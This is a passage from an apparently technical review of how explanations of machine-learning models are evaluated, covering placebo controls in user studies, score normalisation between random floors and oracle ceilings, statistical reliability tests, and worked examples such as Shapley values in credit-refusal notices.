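The other experiment, in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), recruited 189 people through another platform, Prolific, with 63 in each group. Participants chose the age at which hypothetical people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. In ten practice cases, everyone saw the best age after answering. The placebo group then read, for example, that filing at 70 would pay the most. The actionable group read that the person had a long lifespan, so waiting would increase the monthly payments. Participants then answered ten test cases without explanations.

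The two papers use separate data, and their tasks, recruitment and samples differ. The pension paper cites the chess experiment as earlier work. However, the two studies are not fully independent replications, because the same team used the same design and almost the same survey.

| Test result | None | Placebo | Actionable | Placebo against actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 | p = 0.024 |
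| Pension error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 | p = 0.003 |

In both experiments, task scores differed between the two kinds of explanation, but satisfaction with the assistant did not differ significantly (p = 0.85 across the three chess groups, and p = 0.84 for the two explanation groups in the pension experiment). In the pension experiment, an equivalence test found that the average ratings were within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048). This is better evidence of similar satisfaction than the chess result, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that the ratings were equal.

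The satisfaction score may have had little chance of detecting the difference because it averaged responses to three statements, only one of which concerned the explanations. The other two were about enjoying the assistant and enjoying working with it. A separate score for how much the explanations had helped was inconclusive, with no significant difference (p = 0.09) and no evidence of equivalence (p = 0.42).

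Some ratings did correlate with performance. People who felt better prepared by the practice made smaller errors in the pension test (r = −0.39), as did people who rated the explanations as more helpful (r = −0.32). Satisfaction with the assistant was almost unrelated to error (r = −0.07). Shymanski and colleagues suggest that people who do well give better ratings regardless of which explanation they received.

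The benefit of actionable explanations over no explanation is less certain than their benefit over a placebo. In the chess test, actionable explanations did not significantly outperform no explanation. In the pension test, they significantly increased participants' accuracy bonus (p = 0.036), but the reduction in error was not significant (p = 0.07). The 70 people in the chess test made 208 attempts, and if the analysis treated these as independent, the true p-value is probably higher.

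The timing of the measurement also matters. In the chess practice, while help was still available, the placebo group scored 0.130, the actionable group 0.126 and the group without explanations 0.119. Only the placebo group did significantly better than the group without explanations. The advantage of the actionable explanations appeared after participants lost access to the assistant.

A better task score shows that an explanation taught people something about chess or pensions, but it doesn't show that the explanation was faithful. Equal satisfaction ratings are misleading only if researchers treat them as evidence that an explanation was informative.

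### A placebo test without people

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as participants in place of non-expert readers. A separate model had predicted a household's electricity use in each of 60 weeks. The language models judged how large the error in each prediction was, choosing from four ranges, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They always saw the input data, SHAP values and general accuracy figures. Some prompts added a written explanation of the prediction, and others added one written for a different week.

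| Written explanation | Judgements | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| Real | 240 | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| Swapped | 240 | 0.458 | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Confidence was higher with both kinds of text, though the difference was clearly significant for real explanations (p = 0.002) and borderline for swapped ones (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence. The results are compatible with this conclusion, but real explanations produced a slightly larger increase, and a non-significant difference between real and swapped text (p = 0.12) doesn't establish that the content had no effect.

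The accuracy results are weak evidence about whether explanations can help. The error was in the second-smallest range in 29 of the 60 weeks, so always choosing that range would give an accuracy of 0.483, higher than any figure in the table. The explanations also mostly restated in words the SHAP values that the language models already had. In another experiment in the paper, with the same task and apparently the same conditions, accuracy fell from 0.417 without an explanation to 0.392 with a real one, so the small gain in the table is probably noise.

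Explanations lowered accuracy when Lukassen and colleagues altered the input data to make the predictions unreliable. The language models recognised 30 per cent of these cases without an explanation and 15 per cent with one. The experiment had no placebo, so it can't show whether the content of the explanations or merely their presence caused the drop.

Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not direct evidence about people. Explanations do not always make people more confident. In an experiment with about 200 people in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.78 without an explanation, 5.78 with one kind of explanation and 5.70 with another.

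### Random heatmaps and trust

Both the presence and the content of an explanation can affect trust. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people used a classifier's predictions to help them judge whether reviews were deceptive. Highlighting random words significantly increased how often they followed the predictions. They followed 73.4 per cent with random highlighting and 78.7 per cent with the real heatmap (p < 0.001). This measure of trust therefore passed the placebo control, but a study without random highlighting would have attributed too much of the increase in trust to the real heatmap's content.

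Trusting a model more helps people only when its answers are right. The classifier was right 87 per cent of the time, so following it more often usually helped. But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that a language model's reasoning, summaries of that reasoning and explanations written afterwards could all make it harder for people to spot wrong answers. Explanations that presented both the merits and the faults of an answer produced the least false trust. A placebo study should therefore measure trust in right and wrong answers separately.

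Task performance doesn't always distinguish real explanations from placebos. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of people in photographs. The groups given explanations all saw predictions from the same model, but with different heatmaps.

| What participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the explanations (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
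| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and real heatmap | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and heatmap from a flawed model | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The random heatmaps highlighted the background instead of the face, but people rated them well above the middle of the scale for being reasonable and easy to understand. The heatmap groups did not differ significantly in error or in how closely they followed the predictions. Chu and colleagues planned the study to detect a one-year difference, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of 0.7 years.

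### Placebos that mislead

A control explanation can lower people's accuracy, which makes a useless real explanation seem helpful. Suppose people answer 60 per cent of questions correctly without an explanation, 50 per cent with a misleading control and 60 per cent with the real explanation. Accuracy is ten points higher with the real explanation than with the control, but no higher than without an explanation. Researchers can detect this only if they include a group that receives no explanation.

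There is evidence that bad explanations reduce trust. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), people agreed with a video-recognition system least often when its explanations were inaccurate, even less often than when it gave none. Its answers were equally accurate in every group. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Shymanski and colleagues regard random, misleading and false explanations as a separate category and generally unsuitable as a baseline. The placebos in their pension experiment mostly restated known facts.

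In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used control heatmaps that marked the most eye-catching parts of each image and were computed without the classifier. Participants studied examples of the classifier's decisions, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its decisions on new images without any explanations. One classifier used the background to tell huskies from wolves. After three training sessions, people correctly predicted 62.9 per cent of its decisions if they had trained without heatmaps, 61.4 per cent with the control heatmaps and 84.1 per cent with GradCAM heatmaps.

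Colin and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their control group did slightly worse than the group without explanations on two of the three image sets, but slightly better on the third, pictures of leaves. The husky result could occur because eye-catching areas often include the animal, which draws attention away from the background. GradCAM's large advantage on this task doesn't depend on the choice of control, since it beat the group without explanations by almost as much as it beat the control group.

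### Small samples and unsuitable tasks

With n people in each group, a standard comparison of two averages has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. That is 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect, for Eiband and colleagues' groups of ten, and 0.5 for the pension experiment's groups of 63. The two explanation groups in the chess survey had 32 and 35 members, so the survey could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation in satisfaction. Researchers who want to show that a placebo and a real explanation have the same effect need an equivalence test with a sensible margin.

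In the pension experiment, the placebo and no-explanation groups had equivalent errors, using a margin of half a year. But actionable explanations reduced the average error by only 0.35 years compared with no explanation, so the test does not rule out a placebo effect as large as the effect of the real explanations.

Even a large sample won't show a benefit from explanations that add nothing useful to the task. In Colin and colleagues' third image set, people had to predict when a classifier would confuse two kinds of fox, and none of the six attribution methods helped. Heatmaps show which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered, such as the shape of an ear. The same methods had helped with huskies and wolves, where knowing the location was enough.

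The measure of success can also change the conclusion. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2022) repeated a study in which explanations had made professional fraud analysts more accurate. The earlier study used equal numbers of fraudulent and honest transactions and counted every mistake equally. This time they used the actual fraud rate of 15 per cent, measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, and added groups with random and irrelevant explanations. With 500 transactions in each condition, they found no evidence that explanations from LIME, SHAP or a third method helped analysts more than the model's score alone.

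## How to read a gap between real and control explanations

An evaluator can't easily interpret a gap between a real explanation and a random one, in a user study or on an automatic metric, without knowing how large the gap could have been.

### Floor and ceiling

The floor is the average score of random explanations, and the ceiling is the score of the oracle. Together they put any score on a common scale:

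normalised score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the toy model, the slightly wrong order b, a, c, d scored 5.0, with a floor of 3.5 and a ceiling of 5.67. Its normalised score is (5.0 − 3.5)/(5.67 − 3.5), or 0.69. The oracle gets 1, random orders average 0, and the reverse order gets −1. The formula also works when lower scores are better, because both differences then change sign.

A value of 0.69 means that the explanation's score on this metric is 69 per cent of the way from chance to the oracle's score. It is not the share of features in the correct place, which is only two of four.

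Raw scores are especially misleading when evaluators compare models. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) studied comprehensiveness averaged over every number of removals, from one input to all of them. They found 11 studies that compared these averages across models, and they illustrate the problem with two small models. Each has four inputs equal to 1 and an output of 1, but one combines its inputs with "or" and the other with "and". The average scores for random removal orders can be calculated by counting how often a random removal switches off each pair of inputs.

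| Model | Worst order | Random orders, average | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7(a or b) + 0.3(c or d) | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.600 |
| 0.7(a and b) + 0.3(c and d) | 0.650 | 0.833 | 0.925 |

The worst possible order for the "and" model scores higher than the best possible order for the "or" model. This is because removing one input of a pair removes the pair's whole contribution in the "and" model but changes nothing in the "or" model.

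Edin and colleagues normalise scores using the best and worst orders as the limits. (The formula in the paper's text subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, but the algorithm correctly subtracts the lower one.) A random order then averages 0.33 for the "or" model and 0.67 for the "and" model, so a score of 0.5 can be better or worse than chance, depending on the model. If the random average is used as the lower limit instead, a random order averages 0 for both models.

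For real networks, the limits were estimated with a search. The highest possible score on short restaurant and business reviews averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the first model and far below it for the second. Normalising scores by these limits changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of attribution methods. Kendall's τ between the raw and normalised rankings fell as low as 0.25 for models, but never below 0.81 for methods.

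Normalising keeps the methods in the same order on any single text, because it subtracts and divides by the same numbers for every method. It can still change the order of their averages across texts, because it gives more weight to texts where the limits are close together.

A ceiling found by search is less reliable than an oracle, since the highest-scoring explanation may score well because of how the model reacts to strange inputs. Scores can exceed 1 if the search misses the best explanation or the evaluator assumes too low a ceiling. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) introduced a relative score based on the area between the performance curves for random and importance-guided masking. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), word omission scored 129.9 per cent on this scale for one dataset and 174.4 per cent for another. These values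 still indicate how far word omission beat random masking, but they can't be read as percentages of a perfect explanation's score.

### When the floor is unstable or too close to the ceiling

The formula becomes unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close together. Suppose the toy model's coefficients were 1.8, 1.75, 1.75 and 1.7 instead of 4, 2, 1 and 0. The floor would still be 3.5, but the oracle would score only 3.55. A measurement error of 0.05 would then change the normalised value by 1, compared with 0.02 in the original model. Swapping the first two features would give a normalised value of 0.67, almost the same as in the original model, even though the two features now matter almost equally. An evaluator should report the distance between floor and ceiling, and leave scores unnormalised when that distance is no larger than the measurement error.

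A single random explanation makes a poor floor because the scores of the 24 orders in the toy model have a standard deviation of 1.27. One draw in eight gives a floor above 5.0. If the only draw were a, b, d, c, which scores 5.33, the normalised score of b, a, c, d would be −1 instead of 0.69. If it were the oracle order, the formula would divide by zero. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard error of the floor to 0.13.

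The whole distribution of random-order scores is worth reporting too, because it shows how easily chance could produce a given score. The order b, a, c, d has a normalised score of 0.69 but is only 1.2 standard deviations above the floor. In a model with hundreds of features, the same normalised score could be far outside the range that random orders produce.

### Datasets, cases and repeated tests

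Significance tests against random or naive explanations are common, and Dembinsky and colleagues list 15 publications for this kind of check. The result of such a test depends on what the researcher counts as an independent observation. Selbæk and Hammer had 13 real datasets, four kinds of model and 20 random splits, which gave 1,040 combinations. But the splits of a dataset share most of their training rows, and all four models use the same data, so for their main comparisons they averaged the results within each dataset and tested the 13 averages.

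Under a standard formula, m results from one dataset with an average pairwise correlation of r are equivalent to m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent results. With 80 results per dataset and a correlation of 0.5, each dataset would provide about two independent results, so the 1,040 combinations would be equivalent to about 26.

Selbæk and Hammer don't follow their own rule when they correlate their metric with infidelity across all combinations and explanation methods. The correlation is 0.12, with a p-value of 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁵, but that p-value is calculated as if thousands of related scores were independent. With 13 independent datasets, a correlation would have to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

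Pooling also means that the 0.12 partly reflects whether the metrics give high scores to the same datasets. When Selbæk and Hammer compared only the four explanation methods for the same model and data, the average correlation with infidelity was 0.43, which is the figure someone choosing an explanation method needs.

The right unit of analysis depends on the conclusion. To claim that a metric works for one model on one collection of reviews, a researcher can treat independently sampled reviews as the unit. A claim about tabular data in general needs many datasets, even if each one has many rows.

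Testing many metrics or methods also produces false alarms. With 15 independent tests at the 5 per cent level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 per cent. Holm's correction limits this chance to 5 per cent. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Selbæk and Hammer applied it to the six comparisons between their four explanation methods. SHAP's lead over PDP had a p-value of 0.005 before the correction and 0.019 after it.

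They did not correct the tests against their no-explanation control for multiple comparisons because they considered those tests exploratory. Applying Holm's method to the three tests would give adjusted p-values of 0.004 for SHAP, 0.023 for PDP and 0.082 for ALE, so their conclusions would stand.

A less strict correction, Benjamini–Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied it when testing whether attributions for 116 sparse-autoencoder features matched the effects of artificially changing those features. Four of eight tests on a linear model and two of seven on a neural network remained significant. On the linear model, SHAP's scores tracked the size of the effects (correlation 0.256) but not their direction (−0.054), a failure that reporting only the successful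 test would have hidden.

### Good on average, unreliable on one case

A metric or explanation can be clearly better than chance on average and still be wrong about many individual cases. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compared attributions with random orders on 30 sales series. The attributions did significantly better on average, both when the researchers masked the highest-scoring parts of the input first and when they restored them first, but some series differed substantially from the average.

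These two results are compatible because a mean gap can be statistically significant even when the real explanation often scores below the random one. Suppose the gaps between real and random scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of half a standard deviation. With 30 cases, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.01, yet the real explanation scores below the random one in 31 per cent of cases. With 8,000 cases, a mean gap of only 0.05 standard deviations would be highly significant, but the real explanation would score lower in 48 per cent of cases.

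Comprehensiveness ranked the real explanation higher in 76.7 per cent of Chan and colleagues' pairs on BERT. Under the same assumption, that corresponds to an average gap of 0.73 standard deviations. Averaging over ten independent texts would raise the 76.7 per cent to about 99 per cent.

### Reliability tests from psychology

Psychologists face a similar problem when they measure something with no known right answer, such as a personality trait. They check whether different raters and different tests agree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied these checks to image attributions. In their analogy, each image is a rater that ranks the attribution methods using the metric's scores. They measured agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha:

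α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Identical rankings for every image give 1, and random rankings give about 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

The experiment tested four attribution methods on one small convolutional network, using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. An edge map served as a control, and 100 random pixel orders served as the floor. Two of the three metrics removed up to 100 pixels, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels. The third correlated each pixel's score with the effect of removing that pixel alone. The table gives α for two replacement values.

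| Metric | Mean colour, with edge map | Mean colour, real methods only | Random colours, real methods only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring pixels first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Lowest-scoring pixels first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

No α value in the study was above 0.48. Including the edge map raised some of the values because its rank was more consistent than those of the real methods. α therefore depends on which methods the tester includes, and adding a very bad one can make a metric look more reliable.

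The methods also ranked in nearly opposite ways under the two removal orders. When the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, either gradient multiplied by input or SHAP did best, depending on the replacement value. When the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first, the edge map and a method called deep Taylor decomposition did best, although the edge map doesn't use the network. Both give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, which can be replaced with little effect on the prediction. Signed methods had a further disadvantage in this order, because their lowest-scoring pixels were those with the most negative scores instead of those closest to zero.

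For SHAP, the scores from the two pixel-removal orders had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A high score is good on one metric but bad on the other, so unless Tomsett and colleagues reversed one of the signs, SHAP tended to look good on one metric for the images where it looked bad on the other. A likely cause is that some predictions fall whichever pixels are removed. Subtracting a separate random floor for each image would reduce this shared effect.

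A low α doesn't prove that a metric is invalid. If two methods are equally faithful, even a perfect metric has no consistent order to find, and if one method is better for frogs and another for ships, the ranking should change between images. Nor does a low α rule out comparing averages. If α is the reliability of one image's ranking, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing gives the reliability of an average over k images:

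reliability = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

Averaging over 100 images raises an α of 0.13 to 0.94, but it reduces only random variation. If a metric systematically favours edge maps, averaging over more images would make it favour them more reliably.

Tomsett and colleagues stress that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity, and that their numbers apply to one model and task. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, repeated two of the checks on another type of metric. They made mosaics of four photographs, two of them from the class being explained, and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on those two. For a ResNet-50 network, α reached 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars but fell to 0.71 on a mixture of ImageNet classes. For the smaller VGG-11 network, it stayed below 0.6.

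These metrics are more consistent, but Fresz and colleagues point out that an explanation can get a perfect score by marking a single pixel in one of the right photographs. Such an explanation picks out a right photograph but doesn't show what the network used within it. MetaQuantus, another test of consistency, has the same weakness.

### What failing and passing a control show

Testing a metric with a control assumes that the metric measures some property and that the control has little of it. If the control gets a high score, one of these assumptions is false or the software has a fault. How strongly the result counts against the metric therefore depends on the evidence that the control has little of the property. That evidence is strong for random scores drawn separately for many inputs, but weaker for a spot at the centre of every image, which may be partly right.

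Passing a control doesn't show that a metric is valid. Consider a metric that returns 1 if an explanation's correlation with the true attribution exceeds 0.1, and 0 otherwise. For a model with 1,000 features, the correlation between random scores and the truth has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Fewer than one random explanation in 1,000 exceeds 0.1, so the floor is close to 0. The oracle has a correlation of 1, so the ceiling is 1.

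If one real method's explanations have a correlation of 0.2 and another's have 0.9, both methods score 1. The metric can't rank them, even though it separates each from noise more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A metric that separates real explanations from random ones and gives the oracle a perfect score may therefore still be unable to rank two real methods.

Nobody could use this metric in practice, because it requires the true attribution, but it is enough to refute the inference. A weaker version with the cut-off at 0 also refutes it in the toy model. Half of the 24 orders have a positive correlation with the truth, so an explanation that scores 1 beats half of them and ties with the rest. If a tie counts as half a win, the metric's diagnosticity is 75 per cent, close to the best figure in Chan and colleagues' experiment.

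A metric can distinguish real explanations from random ones and still miss smaller errors. CoSy, for example, separated correct class names from random ones but could miss descriptions that were too narrow. A damage ladder is a better test because it includes small errors. Passing a control is stronger evidence for a metric when a bad metric would be likely to fail. If nine out of ten useless metrics could pass, a pass is only weak evidence that a metric is good.

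### The Rashomon-set study

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) conclude too much from a random control in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. They studied groups of models with nearly equal accuracy, called Rashomon sets. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose squared error was within 15 per cent of the best, which left 16 models of house prices and 27 of wine quality. They then checked whether SHAP and LIME explanations satisfied five rules.

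The first rule is that shifting a feature with a larger score should change the prediction more than an equal shift in a feature with a smaller score. The researchers counted how often this failed for the highest- and lowest-scoring features. They also computed the rank correlation between all the scores and the effects of the shifts.

| Result | House prices, SHAP | House prices, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
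|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule violated | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Rank correlation | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.290 | 0.313 |
| Ratio of the top two scores doesn't match the ratio of their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random attributions had a rank correlation of about 0, while the real explanations had much higher correlations. This difference is evidence that the explanations contain some information about how the models respond to the shifts. Spieker and colleagues conclude from it that the violations are not artefacts of the metric, but the control can't show whether the remaining violations come from wrong explanations or from a rule that correct explanations also break.

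Exact Shapley values can break the first rule even for a simple linear model. Let f = 2a + b, where a and b are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Shapley values are 2a and b. If a is 0.1 and b is 3, the Shapley values are 0.2 and 3, so b has the larger score. But shifting a moves the output twice as far as shifting b by the same amount. The rule fails whenever b is more than twice as far from 0 as a is, which happens for 30 per cent of inputs.

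Every explanation in this example is correct, yet the average rank correlation is only 0.41, though still well above the random value of 0. A mismatch between the rule and the explanation can therefore produce violations even when the correlation is far above random. The mismatch arises because Shapley values measure a feature's contribution relative to its average, while the rule tests the model's sensitivity to a further change. An explanation that gives slopes would follow the rule perfectly here, which may partly explain why LIME did slightly better than SHAP, if the researchers used LIME's slopes directly.

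The type of model could also cause violations. All the selected models used decision trees, so their predictions change in steps, and a small shift may have no effect. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the size of the shift, which they chose from preliminary experiments, and they tested only 50 inputs. They also say a violation doesn't necessarily mean the explanation method has failed. That caution is better supported than the claim about artefacts. Supporting that claim would require a positive control, such as exact explanations of a model with known coefficients.

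Under another of the five rules, when two models have different top features, each should be more sensitive to its own. By chance, 75 per cent of pairs would violate this rule if each half of the condition held independently half the time. The observed rates were close to that, at 76 per cent for SHAP and 72 per cent for LIME on house prices, and 66 per cent for SHAP on wine.

### When faithfulness itself is underspecified

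The mismatch between contributions and sensitivities is an example of a wider problem. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons why faithfulness metrics may disagree. Researchers may have different ideas of what faithfulness is. They may share a general idea but turn it into different precise requirements. Or they may agree on the exact quantity but estimate it with different errors.

They argue that the second reason explains most of the disagreement among the metrics they examined. They rewrote eight metrics in a common form, which specifies the inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable change in the model's output, and how to combine the results. All eight use the model's outputs to score an explanation, but they rest on different assumptions about what the explanation means.

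Their case study concerns the notices US lenders must send to explain their main reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the predicted log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally between credit history and credit use, giving 2 to each, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4.

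The table extends the example to three possible measures of a two-reason notice. The last row is the floor, averaged over all six pairs.

| Reasons in the notice | Average Shapley value | Average effect of correcting one reason alone | Effect of correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, enquiries | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| Credit history, credit use | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Credit history, late payments | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
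| Random pair | 2.38 | 3.38 | 6.08 |

Each notice is the best possible answer on one measure, although credit use and late payments would do equally well on the last measure. The first two notices score below random on the other two measures. After normalisation, the notice that is perfect by Shapley value scores −1 on the effect of correcting one reason alone, and the notice that is perfect on that effect scores −1 by Shapley value. A tester who used either notice as an oracle could wrongly reject a metric that correctly measured something else.

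Controls can resolve the third kind of disagreement. If two metrics are meant to estimate the same quantity, testing them on a model with a known answer will show which is more accurate. Controls can also show that a metric fails to implement its own definition. They can't establish which of the three columns a credit notice should follow, because that depends on the notice's purpose. A notice meant to divide up responsibility should avoid counting a joint effect twice, while one meant to help applicants find errors in their records should favour the factors whose correction would help most. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal rules don't settle this choice. The rules and their purpose give more guidance on which applicant to use for comparison, favouring someone close to the approval threshold over someone with an excellent record.

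Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement value is part of the requirement or a source of measurement error, and their analysis doesn't cover tests that retrain the model, such as ROAR. Controls that use only outputs can't distinguish models that compute the same outputs in different ways, like the two decision trees that tested their features in a different order. For such models, it also matters which idea of faithfulness is used.

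Using a feature that the model provably ignores makes the test depend less on these choices. Changing that feature never affects the output, whatever values the other features take, so all three measures in the table would assign it zero importance. An explanation that ranks it first is therefore wrong by all three. The feature should also be statistically independent of the others, because attributions that account for correlations could otherwise assign it importance.
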